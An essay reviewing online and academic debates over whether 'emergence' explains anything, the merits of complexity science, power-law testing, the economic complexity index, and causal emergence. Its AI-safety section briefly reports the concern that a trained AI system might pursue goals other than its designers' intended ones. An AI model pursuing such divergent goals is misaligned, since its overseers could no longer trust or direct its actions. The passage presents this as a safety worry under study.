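He gave someone who had attempted a more careful definition a numbered list of further questions. He first asked whether emergence is a fact about the thing itself or about a person's view of it, and, if it is about the view, whether it describes knowledge or ignorance. One reader's account of Langton's ant treats emergence as ignorance. The "ant" moves over a grid of black and white squares, turning right on white and left on black, and switches the colour of each square as it goes. It moves irregularly for about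 10,000 steps, then settles into a repeating cycle of 104 steps that carries it away diagonally. As far as anyone knows, it always does this eventually. The reader called the diagonal path emergent because he could state the rules but had no simple model of how they led to it. By that definition, the path would stop being emergent once somebody found such a model.

Coarse-graining reflects knowledge of a system. One reader thought it remarkable and lucky that equations that leave out molecules predict the flow of water so well. Knowing that a system can be modeled this way tells us that most of its details do not matter, which is probably the most useful thing scientists mean by emergence.

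### Superconductivity and its absence

HI also asked whether superconductivity and ferromagnetism, the kind of magnetism found in iron, were not perfect examples of emergent phenomena. "Yes," Yudkowsky replied. "So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism. That's the problem." It would be a serious problem, because a word that applies equally to a property and to its absence gives no information about either.

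A commenter called Perplexed denied that the lack of superconductivity is emergent. A material that does not superconduct is made of smaller pieces that do not superconduct either, so the whole has no new property. An anonymous commenter then suggested that the two sides meant different things by "non-superconductivity". The word can mean ordinary conductivity, in which a metal carries current with some resistance. That is emergent, because conductivity does not exist at the level of quantum fields. The word can also mean the absence of superconductivity, which is not emergent, because it is true of a single electron as well as a plank of wood.

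If Yudkowsky meant ordinary conductivity, his remark was true. But another commenter, revisiting the exchange in 2025, objected that the remark would then be no problem for anyone, since two different things can both be emergent. If he meant absence, the remark would have been damaging if true, but Perplexed had shown it was false. The 2025 commenter thought Yudkowsky must have meant absence and simply been wrong, because he was too intelligent to have made an irrelevant remark.

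Many metals conduct electricity with some resistance when warm and superconduct below a critical temperature. Both behaviours are emergent, because they come from electrons interacting in the same piece of metal. Someone who knows only that the metal's electrical behaviour is emergent cannot say whether it has any resistance now, or how cold it must get to lose it. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the word "emergence" predicts very little, but not his claim that it covers everything.

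Perplexed's argument also has an exception. Each atom in a piece of iron is a tiny magnet. When the iron is hot enough, the atoms point in all directions and their effects cancel, so the piece is not a magnet. The whole lacks a property that every part has because of how the parts are arranged. An absence can therefore be emergent in special cases, but Yudkowsky's reply works only if absences are emergent in general.

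### Three attempts at a definition

Eric Raymond, a programmer known for his writing on open-source software, commented on several of Yudkowsky's essays, and Yudkowsky replied in 2009. Raymond thought that calling intelligence "emergent" expresses a specific belief, that no possible account of intelligence has only neurons and subsystems of neurons as its explanatory units. Yudkowsky replied that many people had told him the word had a useful meaning, but the meaning was different every time. He guessed that the next defender of the word would find Raymond's definition not quite right. He thought people should not use such words with each other, just as two theologians in a discussion should have to say what they mean by "God" instead of using the word.

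*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a 2017 LessWrong post by DragonGod, provided a test of this guess. It defines a property of a system as emergent if the property comes from the interaction of the parts and no part has it to any degree. Size and mass are not emergent, because elementary particles have them, so the word does not apply to everything larger than a quark. The definition also gives a prediction. If human consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then individual neurons are not conscious at all. The consciousness of a hive mind with conscious members would not be emergent.

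The prediction has some content, because panpsychists, who believe that consciousness exists in small amounts throughout nature, would reject it. But it is hard to check, since nobody can detect consciousness in a neuron, and it does not describe how conscious beings behave, which is what Yudkowsky asked about.

DragonGod insisted that this definition and Raymond's were the same. A commenter doubted it, and each thought the other had the burden of proof. The example of water suggests that the commenter was right. No single molecule is liquid, so liquidity is emergent by DragonGod's definition. But physicists can explain liquidity using only molecules and the attractions between them, so it is not emergent on the plainest reading of Raymond's definition. Only Raymond's definition comes close to strong emergence. DragonGod apparently disagreed with Raymond while believing they agreed, which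 supports Yudkowsky's guess.

Another commenter found a different fault in the definition. It counts having a mass of more than a kilogram as emergent, just like the ability to appreciate Mozart, because a human brain has that property and none of its neurons do. Having *some* mass is not emergent, since the neurons have it too. Defenders usually exclude dull cases like this by requiring the new property to be of a "different kind" from those of the parts, but the commenter thought such requirements were as vague as the word they were meant to clarify.

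Someone then tried to repair the definition by treating a property as a scale and calling it emergent if the whole has a place on the scale but the parts do not. This excludes weight, because a neuron has a weight. It is meant to include running Microsoft Windows. The proposer had learned why this matters from building computers, where a better processor is no improvement if it does not fit the socket. The critic answered that people can choose which things belong on a scale. Consciousness stops being emergent if they put neurons on its scale at zero, and size becomes emergent if electrons have no definite size, as some physicists might say.

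The proposer withdrew everything except the closing point that a system has connected parts, and that understanding each part or each pair is not enough to understand the whole. That point is true. The proposer still thought it unfair to dismiss a technical term because people misuse it, but conceded that this one might confuse more than it helps.

*Emergence Spirals* accepts that people overuse the word "emergence" and offers a narrower definition that excludes most of what a system produces. Something is emergent if it is more complex than the sum of its parts and has more in common with some other large-scale thing than with those parts. The heat and noise from traffic are not emergent because they add disorder. An eye is made of cells, as a toe is, but it resembles a camera more than a cell. Eyes have evolved separately more than twenty times. A slime mould looking for food lays down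 a network of tubes that can look strikingly like the Tokyo railway map.

The post's author argued in the comments that such analogies do give predictions. Neurons that are used grow stronger, for example, so what biologists know about natural selection may suggest good questions about the brain. This is the most direct attempt to give Yudkowsky what he asked for. A reader replied with one of Yudkowsky's older arguments against reasoning by analogy. Companies compete, produce offshoots and die, but they do not evolve as animals do, because the copying works differently. An offshoot resembles its parent company only loosely, so any advantage fades within a few generations, whereas DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million bases. When an analogy does succeed, it is because the two things share a mechanism. Slime moulds and railway engineers both need to connect many places without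 wasting material, and someone who knows that can predict that their networks will be similar without knowing that either one is emergent.

Other readers asked what "complex" meant. The author replaced the word with "intricately ordered", which did little to settle the question. One commenter thought the whole approach missed the point, because people who dislike a criticism of an idea often invent another idea and give it the same name, which leaves the criticism unanswered. The author replied that Yudkowsky should have improved the concept instead of discarding it because some people used it badly.

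### Whether Yudkowsky attacked a straw man

*Emergence Spirals* also accuses Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man when he equates emergence with magic. The accusation rests partly on a misreading. The post attributes to him the view that things like eyes are not real in any meaningful sense, but he had no objection to talk of eyes or wings. It is fairer to question whether people really use "emergence" to mean something magical, because he had named nobody who did.

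One commenter looked for such people by searching the web for "the power of emergence". The first page of results included an interview with Steven Johnson, the author of a popular book on emergence in ants, brains and cities, who said, "Emergence is something magical that happens in certain systems." Other results were from writers who credited emergence itself with powers, and one who said that a termite mound is emergent but a computer is not.

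Others were unimpressed. One argued that most writing on any subject is bad, so a search for a mystical-sounding phrase will find mystical writing whatever careful people think. Yudkowsky had quoted Lord Kelvin on vitalism, but no comparable authority on emergence. The person who had run the search replied that these were prominent results, not the worst available, and that Johnson was the sort of respectable author Yudkowsky might have had in mind.

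Johnson's quotation is weak evidence for the charge that people treat emergence as magic. Right after the word "magical", he explains that a higher order results when simple agents follow simple rules, and he gives ants as an example. Even the person who found the quotation took the word figuratively. The 2007 thread itself has better evidence. One reader appealed to "the principles of emergence" to argue that pain has causal power of its own, and that this power, rather than the chemical reactions in neurons, makes a person in pain behave differently. Another linked to a philosophy paper that argued against reductionism and, in that reader's opinion, used "emergence" in a way indistinguishable from magic.

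Some of the criticism also comes from complexity scientists. Petter Holme's *Emergence* (2022) is a tongue-in-cheek dialogue between a voice that finds emergence trivial and one that finds it profound. The first voice says that emergence lets biologists talk about cells while doctors talk about tissues, and that nobody finds this strange. The second brings up the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to line up with their neighbours. It is about the simplest model of its kind, yet the two-dimensional version took enormous effort to solve and nobody has solved the three-dimensional one. The first voice replies that hard mathematics does not make emergence an enigma. Numbers have depths too, it says, but people use them every day, and emergence should likewise be "a helpful concept in many discussions but nothing to mystify".

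The same voice admits that the complex systems community has sometimes promoted itself "with mystical, spiritual overtones". Holme warned that the piece was not fully fact-checked, and when the other voice asks for names, the first gives comically unreliable answers. But a researcher in the field would be unlikely to joke about this habit if it were unknown there.

The mystical use of "emergence" that Yudkowsky criticized does exist. He wrote that the word is *commonly* used as an explanation, but nobody in these discussions measured how common this is, and the evidence supports only "sometimes". He also barely examined the careful use. One commenter remarked in 2025 that distinguishing weak from strong emergence would have saved a lot of trouble.

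### Which premises survive

The argument about central control refutes the premise that "emergent" applies to everything and so rules out nothing. A hive commanded by its queen would not be emergent in Jadagul's sense, nor would a traffic jam caused by a pile-up, and people have been wrong about such cases. But the argument does not refute the premise that "Intelligence is emergent" tells materialists nothing new about minds, because they had already ruled out the alternatives.

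DragonGod's definition is a less successful challenge to the same premise, because it must either count a brain's weight as emergent or rely on an undefined "difference in kind". The definition in *Emergence Spirals* excludes more, but its predictions depend on mechanisms that someone has to find separately.

Readers who said that "emergence" only classifies phenomena were challenging Yudkowsky's premise that people accept the word as an answer and stop looking. They showed that many people do not. The straw-man charge also weakens his premise, from a claim that people commonly make this mistake to a claim that they sometimes do. Neither objection affects his advice to those who do make it, and because the word has many rival definitions, even careful speakers have a reason to say which one they mean.

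Hardly anyone disputed Yudkowsky's starting point, that an explanation must change what people expect to see. DragonGod and *Emergence Spirals* both tried to meet that requirement. Holme's dialogue comes closest to challenging it. The dialogue presents emergence as valuable because it makes different levels of description possible, and a concept can be useful for that without predicting anything by itself. Yudkowsky could have accepted this use of emergence too, as long as nobody called it an explanation.

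## The dispute over complexity science as a field

Someone can accept all of Yudkowsky's case against "emergence" and still think complexity science is worthwhile, because a researcher can build an agent-based model of a market without using the word. The field's value depends on whether it has its own methods and whether they have produced results that physicists, biologists and economists would not have reached anyway.

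In 2021 a writer with several years' experience building simulations recommended complexity science to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about using evidence to do the most good. A commenter with a background in theoretical physics, djbinder, replied that the field has no "secret sauce" for studying complicated systems and has made no progress on them. The exchange that followed covers most of the arguments on both sides, some of them already decades old.

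### Whether complex systems have anything in common

djbinder thought the only meaningful definition of a complex system is one that nobody can yet analyse mathematically. Systems that share only this need have nothing else in common, and he compared studying them to studying all the animals that are not jellyfish, snails, lemurs or stingrays. He added that complexity scientists do not even keep to the definition, since they like to talk about the Ising model, which physicists solved exactly in 1944, at least in two dimensions.

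The post's author defined a complex system differently, as one in which surprisingly sophisticated behaviour comes from parts that follow apparently simple rules. By this definition, an airliner is merely complicated, because engineers designed it from the top down and it behaves predictably. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) quotes a similar definition that the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1962. Simon's complex system has many parts that interact "in a non-simple way", so that working out the properties of the whole is "not a trivial matter". Simon's definition avoids the problem with the lemurs, because having many interacting parts is a real similarity. But it applies to nearly everything that biologists and social scientists study, and does not show that all those things obey common laws.

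Complexity scientists had trouble with the definition too. The science journalist John Horgan (1995), in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, reported that the physicist Seth Lloyd had listed at least 31 definitions of complexity. The most publicized one placed complexity at "the edge of chaos". Christopher Langton and Norman Packard experimented with cellular automata, the family of grid-based systems that includes the Game of Life, and concluded that a system's ability to store and process information peaks in a narrow range between repetitive and chaotic behaviour. Melanie Mitchell and James Crutchfield, who also worked at the Santa Fe Institute, ran their own experiments, which did not support this. Mitchell complained that the idea's supporters responded to criticism by changing the definition.

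The institute's most ambitious hope was a unified theory. John Holland, a computer scientist there, suggested that general principles govern economies, ecologies, immune systems and embryos, and that these principles would point to solutions for problems as different as AIDS and trade imbalances. Mitchell, his former student, told Horgan that she did not know what a unified theory would mean. Simon expected "a bust on the notion of unification". Anderson, who sat on the institute's board, warned that a principle that works at one level need not work at every level, a view consistent with his paper *More Is Different*. Horgan thought that without a unified theory, the institute would be just another place where people use computers to work on problems in their own fields.

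djbinder made much the same complaint 26 years later. In his view, the field's precise concepts, such as phase transitions and criticality, come from physics and mathematics, and students can learn them from ordinary textbooks. The others, such as "emergence" and "self-organization", are too vague to be useful, and on "emergence" he referred readers to Yudkowsky's essay. He found it strange that he had never seen complexity scientists discuss effective field theory, the precise mathematics that physicists use for coarse-graining.

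The post's author admitted that there had been vagueness and hype, but thought the common label had led to interdisciplinary work that would not otherwise have happened. Economists had borrowed from physics since the nineteenth century, but the borrowing had slowed by the late twentieth, and complexity scientists brought in new ideas. Even Steven Strogatz, whose textbook djbinder recommended in place of complexity science, had been an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute. Another reader liked the idea of a department where students could learn about all these systems together, but worried that they would graduate with many methods and no problems to apply them to. djbinder replied that scientists have always taken ideas from one another, and that an idea that fails to spread to a new field is usually no use there.

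The author also conceded that most complexity scientists rarely mention complexity or emergence in their published papers, which look like rigorous work on a particular subject. djbinder took this as a sign that the scientists had failed to make the concepts useful. He was probably right about the concepts, but the papers may still be good. The omission also makes it hard to assess the field by its results, because its best work may look like ordinary economics or biology.

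### Power laws and critical points

djbinder's main example of misused physics was the power law. A quantity *x* follows a power law if the probability of each value is proportional to *x*^(−α), where α is a constant, usually between 2 and 3. There is no typical size. If α is 2.5, values above 150 are about 32 times rarer than values above 15, and values above 1,500 are 32 times rarer again.

Physicists associate power laws with critical points. At the temperature where iron is about to lose its magnetism, for example, patches of aligned atoms appear in every size, and many measurements follow power laws. djbinder objected to inferring a critical state from power laws in city populations or stock prices, because physicists normally have to set the temperature or pressure very exactly to see critical behaviour, and nobody does this for a city.

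The physicist Per Bak's answer was self-organized criticality. As grains fall on a sandpile, its slopes steepen until they start to slide, and Bak argued that the resulting avalanches keep the pile at a critical point without outside adjustment. In his model, small avalanches are common and large ones rare, following a power law. He thought the same theory might cover earthquakes, extinctions, stock-market crashes and brain waves. Sidney Nagel, a physicist at the University of Chicago, told Horgan that the theory did not even describe a sandpile very well. The pile in his laboratory alternated between stillness and large avalanches. Bak replied that other experiments had confirmed his model. djbinder's claim that attempts to find critical behaviour without fine-tuning have "basically all failed" is stronger than this disagreement justifies.

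Even a good fit to a power law would not show that sandpiles and stock markets have anything in common. Exam marks and the apparent brightness of galaxies can both follow a bell curve, but few people would look for a common cause. Crutchfield thought that a useful theory needs mechanisms as well as statistics, and that "if a theory applies to everything, it may really apply to nothing". Yudkowsky made a similar objection to "emergence" twelve years later. A power law can also arise without a critical point. For example, if new web pages tend to link to pages that already have many links, the number of links per page will follow a power law.

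It is also hard to tell whether data follow a power law at all. Researchers used to plot the frequency of each value with logarithmic scales on both axes, look for a straight line and measure its slope. A true power law does give a straight line, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that other distributions can look almost as straight. The most troublesome is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Using values for the two distributions that they tried in their tests, one can work out how much rarer large values become with each tenfold increase:

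| Threshold rises | Power law (α = 2.5) | Log-normal (μ = 0.3, σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| from 15 to 150 | 32 times rarer | 12 times rarer |
| from 150 to 1,500 | 32 times rarer | 41 times rarer |
| from 1,500 to 15,000 | 32 times rarer | about 140 times rarer |

The two distributions give very different probabilities for sufficiently extreme events. But a sample of a hundred values above 15 will rarely include one above 1,500, so it contains little evidence about the range where they differ most.

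Clauset and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure. The researcher finds the power law that best fits the data and measures the largest gap between the two. A computer then generates thousands of artificial data sets from that power law, fits a new power law to each and measures the gap again. If at most one in ten of the artificial sets fits as badly as the real data, the researcher rejects the power law. Otherwise, the researcher compares it with alternatives such as the log-normal.

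They applied this to 24 data sets that people had suspected of following power laws. Seven failed, including those for earthquakes, wildfires and the wealth of the richest Americans. The other 17 passed, but only the frequency of words in *Moby Dick* was "truly convincing", because no other distribution was a serious competitor. The populations of American cities could follow either a power law or a log-normal distribution. Earthquakes could follow a power law only if it had a cut-off that made the very largest ones rarer. This does not necessarily refute Bak's theory, since the size of a sandpile also limits the size of its avalanches.

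How much this matters depends on how the power law is used. Clauset and colleagues pointed out that a network engineer planning for rare overloads may only need to know that very large values occur more often than they would under a bell curve. Inferring a mechanism from the shape of the distribution, as Bak did, requires much stronger evidence. The tests also apply only to how often different values of one quantity occur. Biologists who measure how an animal's heart rate changes with its weight are studying the relation between two quantities, though people call both kinds of result "scaling laws". djbinder discussed city sizes and animal bodies together, but the statistical objection applies only to the city sizes.

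Network scientists had a similar dispute. Many believed that real networks are typically "scale-free", meaning that the number of links per node follows a power law. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) tested this and found the strongest level of evidence in only 4 per cent of networks and the weakest level in 52 per cent. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, while a few biological and technological networks were strongly scale-free. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) replied in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* that nobody should expect real data to follow a perfect power law. They used a definition that allows deviations as long as the exponent for the largest values stays the same, and found that scale-free networks are much less rare. Their definition is reasonable, but it makes "scale-free" a weaker claim about any particular network.

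Many people evidently accepted power laws on poor evidence, as djbinder said. But the paper that did most to expose the mistake came largely from complexity scientists. Clauset worked at the Santa Fe Institute and Newman at a centre for complex systems at the University of Michigan. So the field had a habit of overclaiming, but some of its members were able and willing to correct it.

### The case for simulation

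The forum post emphasized agent-based models more than power laws, and used the Covid-19 pandemic to explain why. Governments could count cases and deaths, but those totals depended on how millions of people behaved. An agent-based model can represent people with different jobs, contacts and levels of risk, including some who ignore a lockdown. A government can then test a policy on the model before imposing it on the public.

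One such model, from Imperial College London, helped persuade the British government to introduce a lockdown. Its builders had hurriedly adapted it from influenza code that was about ten years old. Critics complained that the code was overcomplicated and poorly tested, and that the model did not account for people changing their behaviour without being told to. The post's author partly accepted these criticisms but thought they applied to this one model rather than to the method, and wanted governments to pay for better models before the next emergency.

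The author also acknowledged that each new subject needs a new model, and that adding detail creates more opportunities for error. Chaos rules out exact forecasts, so a model can usually give only a range of plausible outcomes. The author still preferred any explicit model to the vague one a policymaker would otherwise have in his head, because writing down assumptions helps people notice contradictions between them. That is a good reason to build models, but not to trust their results. A precise-looking forecast based on bad assumptions could mislead a policymaker more than an admission of ignorance would.

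Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found the Santa Fe Institute, told Horgan that many people there suffered from what he called the reminiscence syndrome. They noticed that a simulation resembled something in nature and immediately treated it as a decent model, though he thought the resemblance was usually accidental. The biologist John Maynard Smith had twice spent a week at the institute and called artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike processes in computers, "basically a fact-free science".

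Horgan went further and argued that the whole field rested on a bad inference, that because simple rules can produce complicated patterns in a computer, simple rules must underlie many of the complicated patterns in the world. The inference is invalid, but Horgan thought a paper by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and others had refuted it by showing that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, because knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. That argument would count equally against models of the climate or of groundwater, which scientists use all the time. Cowan's complaint is more useful because a modeller can answer it by comparing the model's predictions with new data.

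djbinder had no quarrel with agent-based models. He thought that people who want to discuss them should do so, and that calling them "complex systems" adds nothing. The author granted that it might have been better to write a separate post about simulation. By the end they agreed that mathematical methods from physics can help other disciplines, and disagreed about whether anyone needs a special field for it.

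### A method and its successes

Two years later, people who work on alignment had a similar argument. In December 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Nora Ammann published a written conversation called *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*. Ammann was from PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which supports research into principles shared by brains, societies and other intelligent systems, in the hope that they will also apply to future AI systems.

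Habryka started with a "high prior" that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap". Several times he had worked hard to understand papers from the Santa Fe Institute and elsewhere, then decided that they had no real content. He also thought that a group of researchers needs a common method to make progress. Mathematicians can settle questions with proofs, and experimenters with experiments and statistics, but he suspected that much interdisciplinary work has no equivalent. He also thought that general ability matters more than a mixture of backgrounds. Ammann saw no conflict between the two, since a group can look for both.

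Ammann agreed that some of the work labeled complexity science is hollow, and that one of the papers Habryka had in mind mostly applied a clever technique to an arbitrary subject. But she thought the better work has a common method, because complex systems researchers are united by their mathematical tools rather than their subjects. Habryka liked this answer, because he also thinks of fields as united by their methods. He still wanted to know what the field's "ratchet" was, meaning what lets researchers keep their gains and build on them.

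Her answer was that complexity scientists go back and forth between general models and particular cases, as other scientists do. In the work on power laws, for example, researchers made a general claim, others developed a better test, and parts of the claim failed it. But if complexity science makes progress the way every other science does, djbinder could reasonably ask again why it should be a separate field.

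Ammann thought complexity science does teach some distinctive habits, such as paying attention to how an agent and its environment affect each other. Ammann complained that people simplify a problem by holding the environment fixed, then forget that they did so and conclude that the causes all lie inside the system. For example, if a researcher grows several varieties of wheat in identical soil, any consistent difference in height must come from the seeds. This doesn't show that soil has no effect on height, because the researcher kept the soil the same.

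Another is to take path dependence seriously. In some systems, a small early event determines which of several very different courses they follow, and switching later may be hard. Other systems, such as a growing animal's body, have mechanisms that push them back towards a normal state. Ammann expected economic history to be mostly path-dependent. She thought even economic theories could alter its course, because people who believe a theory act on it.

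Habryka accepted that some systems are very sensitive to their starting conditions, but doubted that economists should spend much effort modelling the influence of their own theories, because supply tends to match demand whether or not anyone has heard of the idea. He also feared that researchers who think too much about the effects of their theories will stop reporting what is true and start campaigning for the society they want. Ammann shared this worry but thought careful people could avoid the danger. She also agreed that theories probably have only a small effect on macroeconomics from year to year, but expected the effect to matter over decades or centuries.

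Ammann's main example of progress was complexity economics. Traditional models often assume that people are rational and alike, and that markets settle into equilibrium, where supply equals demand. Complexity economists use simulations in which people learn, differ from each other and may never reach an equilibrium. She thought this approach deserved credit for explaining financial crises, when the usual assumptions fail, but said she would need to check what its proponents had shown. Habryka read a good deal about economics but seldom came across complexity economics. He contrasted it with cliometrics, the statistical study of economic history, which had taught him a lot.

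Ammann herself pointed out that a more realistic assumption is not always an improvement. It complicates the model, so its value depends on how much it improves the predictions. She admitted that there were fewer visible successes than she would have expected, which made her somewhat less optimistic about the approach. Part of her explanation was that successful ideas become part of mainstream science, and people then stop thinking of them as complexity science. This probably does happen, but the claim needs examples to support it, because someone could make the same excuse for a field with no successes at all.

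### The economic complexity index

During the conversation, Habryka found a possible success on Wikipedia, César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann's economic complexity index. The index supposedly predicts a country's growth five to twenty times better than measures of its governance, competitiveness or education.

The index uses data on exports. Suppose machine tools make up 4 per cent of a country's exports but only 2 per cent of world trade. Its share is twice the world average, so economists say that the country specialises in machine tools. Doing this for every country and product gives a large table of who specialises in what. The index then assigns scores that satisfy two conditions:

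- A country's score is proportional to the average score of the products in which it specialises.
- A product's score is proportional to the average score of the countries that specialise in it.

The two sets of scores are defined in terms of each other, and a computer can solve for both at once, excluding the trivial solution in which all the scores are the same. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) shows mathematically that a country's score can estimate its productive capabilities, even if nobody knows what those capabilities are. Counting the products in which a country specialises predicts growth less well than the score does.

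Habryka's "honest best guess" was that the result was "fake somehow". He expected that a simpler measure, such as past growth, would predict future growth better, and that the index's supporters had compared it with weak alternatives. He searched the web for a refutation and found none. He did find a favourable article from Our World in Data, a website he trusted, and concluded that there was "something more real here" than he had thought.

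Later research gives Habryka some support for changing his mind. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) starts with a model that predicts growth only from a country's initial income, since poor countries tend to catch up with rich ones. Adding the index improves the predictions significantly. The only other variables are the interaction between income and the index, and effects for each period. Because past growth is not included, the comparison does not test his original suspicion.

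The best evidence against his suspicion concerns a related measure called Fitness. It uses the same kind of export data, but a product counts for less if low-scoring countries also export it. *Uncovering key predictors of high-growth firms via explainable machine learning* (2024) cites a 2018 study by Tacchella and others in which Fitness predicted national growth better than the International Monetary Fund did. The Fund's economists know how fast each country has been growing, so a measure that predicts growth better than they do probably contains more than that information. However, Tacchella had helped invent Fitness. The 2024 paper found that Fitness did not work well for individual firms, whose growth was easier to predict from the number of patents related to their main technologies.

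Other results suggest that the index is useful but less reliable than the Wikipedia article implied. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the index correlates strongly with income and future growth, but also describes research in which growth is much easier to predict for some groups of countries than for others. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) proposes a rival measure of capabilities and compares how well the two forecast growth over several periods. Of the four highly developed economies the paper highlights, the rival measure gives a lower score than the index to all but South Korea, which grew fastest.

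*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) examines growth within industries, using the three economies where each activity grew fastest to check whether more complex activities grew fastest in more complex economies. It calls this "not an exact test" because the comparison can show the direction of the effect but can't check the theory in detail.

The index therefore appears to contain real information about growth, though it may not be the best measure of its kind. This is a success for the part of complexity science that studies networks. It provides little evidence about simulated economies that never reach equilibrium, because the index summarizes a country's exports and does not simulate anything. One could accept the index and still doubt everything else Ammann defended.

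At the end of the conversation, Habryka was interested in hearing about more successes. He accepted some of the basic premises, including that formal models of societies and intelligent systems usually leave out too much to predict them well. But he was unsure that a scientific field was the right response. He thought large neural networks might do better, since they can take account of many factors at once and researchers can retrain them to check a result. Ammann replied that an AI's prediction can still change people's behaviour. Garrett Baker, another alignment researcher, has also changed his mind about complexity science.

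### Deep learning and AI research as complex systems

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a more confident case in a 2022 forum post. Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They argued that complexity science applies to AI safety because both neural networks and the communities and companies that build them are complex systems.

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the connections until the network performs well, without anyone deciding what each unit should do. Hendrycks and Woodside pointed out that a single concept may be spread over many units, that the effects of many weak connections do not simply add up, and that some networks can adapt to a new task from a few examples. They regarded these as signs of a complex system. The description is accurate, but the label "complex system"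 alone has the same weakness that Yudkowsky found in "emergence".

Hendrycks and Woodside tried to go further by drawing lessons from *The Systems Bible*, John Gall's partly humorous book about how systems fail. One lesson is that a system divides its goal among its parts, which may then pursue their own goals at the expense of the original one, as when a department cares more about its budget than about the company. Hendrycks and Woodside saw the same problem in the worry that a trained AI system could develop a goal different from the one its designers intended. Another lesson is that nobody can find all the ways a complex system will fail by studying its structure, so researchers need to test real systems rather than rely on proofs alone. A third is that a large system does not behave like a scaled-up copy of a small one, so an AI system that is safe at one size may not be safe at a larger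 size.

These lessons suggest what to look for, but they are loose. Gall's book does not help anyone work out which goals a given network will develop or at what size its behaviour will change. It is also easy to recognise the problem of misaligned goals in a general saying about systems after AI researchers have described it. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that complex systems theory had predicted the problem decades earlier, but that is true only in the sense that a general warning covers many specific failures.

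Their argument about causes is stronger. Safety engineers used to explain an accident as a chain of events that began with a root cause. In many industries they now look at all the conditions that made the accident likely, such as pressure to deliver quickly, competition, a small safety budget or frequent false alarms that people have learned to ignore. Removing the faulty valve that started one accident will not help much if the same conditions soon produce another. Nancy Leveson, an expert on engineering safety, considers an organisation's safety culture the most important condition to fix.

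Hendrycks and Woodside thought AI safety researchers made a similar mistake when they asked how each project would directly prevent a catastrophe. Nobody can prove that a particular smoker's cancer came from smoking, but not smoking is still a good idea. Similarly, it may be impossible to show how better funding, safer habits in laboratories or more interest among leading researchers would prevent a particular disaster, even if they make disasters less likely. They also concluded that the field should support many kinds of research at once. In their view, safety researchers had focused too much on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and neglected other kinds of deep learning.

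The smoking example also shows a limit to their argument. Scientists learned that smoking causes cancer by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, which requires ordinary statistics, not a theory of complex systems. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that nobody can collect data like this on human extinction, and proposed relying on factors that have made other dangerous technologies safer. This is sensible if AI is similar enough to those technologies, but one reader doubted that it is. Engineers have learned from accidents in power stations and aircraft, but the first accident with a sufficiently powerful AI might kill everyone who could learn from it.

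Other readers questioned the reasoning about reductionism and research funding. Hendrycks and Woodside had written that "reductionism is not enough" because the parts of a complex system do not act independently. A commenter replied that scientists can break a system into parts without assuming that the parts are independent, as epidemic models do when they repeatedly calculate how infected people affect everyone else. Another reader objected to the comparison between research and investment. The reader argued that investors spread their money to reduce risk, even if that lowers their average return, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe should do whatever most reduces its probability. The reader still favoured some variety in research because it helps the field discover which approaches work.

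Hendrycks continued to use these ideas in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), which devotes a chapter to complex systems and emphasises that well-meant interventions often have unintended side effects. For example, after one university campus banned single-use water bottles, people bought more sugary bottled drinks because they often forgot to bring a reusable bottle. Around 1900, Argentina taxed bachelors but excused any man who could show that a woman had refused to marry him, so men paid women to say they had refused. The textbook's reading list still includes *The Systems Bible*, alongside a more technical book on computational models of social life.

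*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* makes a related case to policymakers. It argues that present AI systems have the characteristics of complex systems, and proposes principles for governing them based on experience with other complex systems. AI regulators do need to expect companies and users to adapt to new rules, as the Argentine bachelors did. Economists who study incentives would give the same warning, so djbinder could accept it without changing his opinion of complexity science.

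## Whether calling a behaviour emergent predicts anything

Yudkowsky thought an explanation should change what people expect to see, and that "emergence" did not. Since then, some researchers have defined emergence as a quantity they can calculate, and others have applied the word to large language models. Both uses are quantitative, so they test his complaint better than examples such as ants and traffic jams do.

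### A measure of causal emergence

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues claimed that some systems have stronger causal relationships at a coarse level of description than at the most detailed one. They called this causal emergence, and measured it with a quantity called effective information. To calculate it, a researcher takes a system with *n* states, puts it into each state equally often and sees which state comes next. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that state *i* leads to state *j*, and *q*ⱼ is the average of *p*ᵢⱼ over all the starting states, then

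effective information = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ⱼ).

The logarithm serves the same purpose here as in Yudkowsky's scoring rule. Effective information is the average number of bits a forecaster gains by knowing the present state, compared with a forecaster who knows only how often each state occurs overall. If a system has four states and each leads with certainty to a different next state, its effective information is 2 bits. If every state leads to all four with equal probability, knowing the present state doesn't help the forecaster, and the effective information is zero. It is also zero if all four states lead to the same one, because the forecaster can then predict the next state without knowing the present one.

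*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven. From the eighth, it stays where it is. Averaged over all eight starting states, each state has a 1/8 chance of coming next, so a forecaster who doesn't know the present state gives each that probability.

- If the system is in one of the first seven states, a forecaster who knows this gives 1/7 to the state that follows. The gain is log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits.
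- If the system is in state 8, the forecaster gives 1 to what follows. The gain is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

The average is (7 × 0.19 + 3)/8, or about 0.54 bits. The researcher can also group the first seven states as A and treat the eighth as B. A then always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the researcher starts the system in each group half the time, the effective information is 1 bit. This coarser description leaves out detail, yet its effective information is almost half a bit higher.

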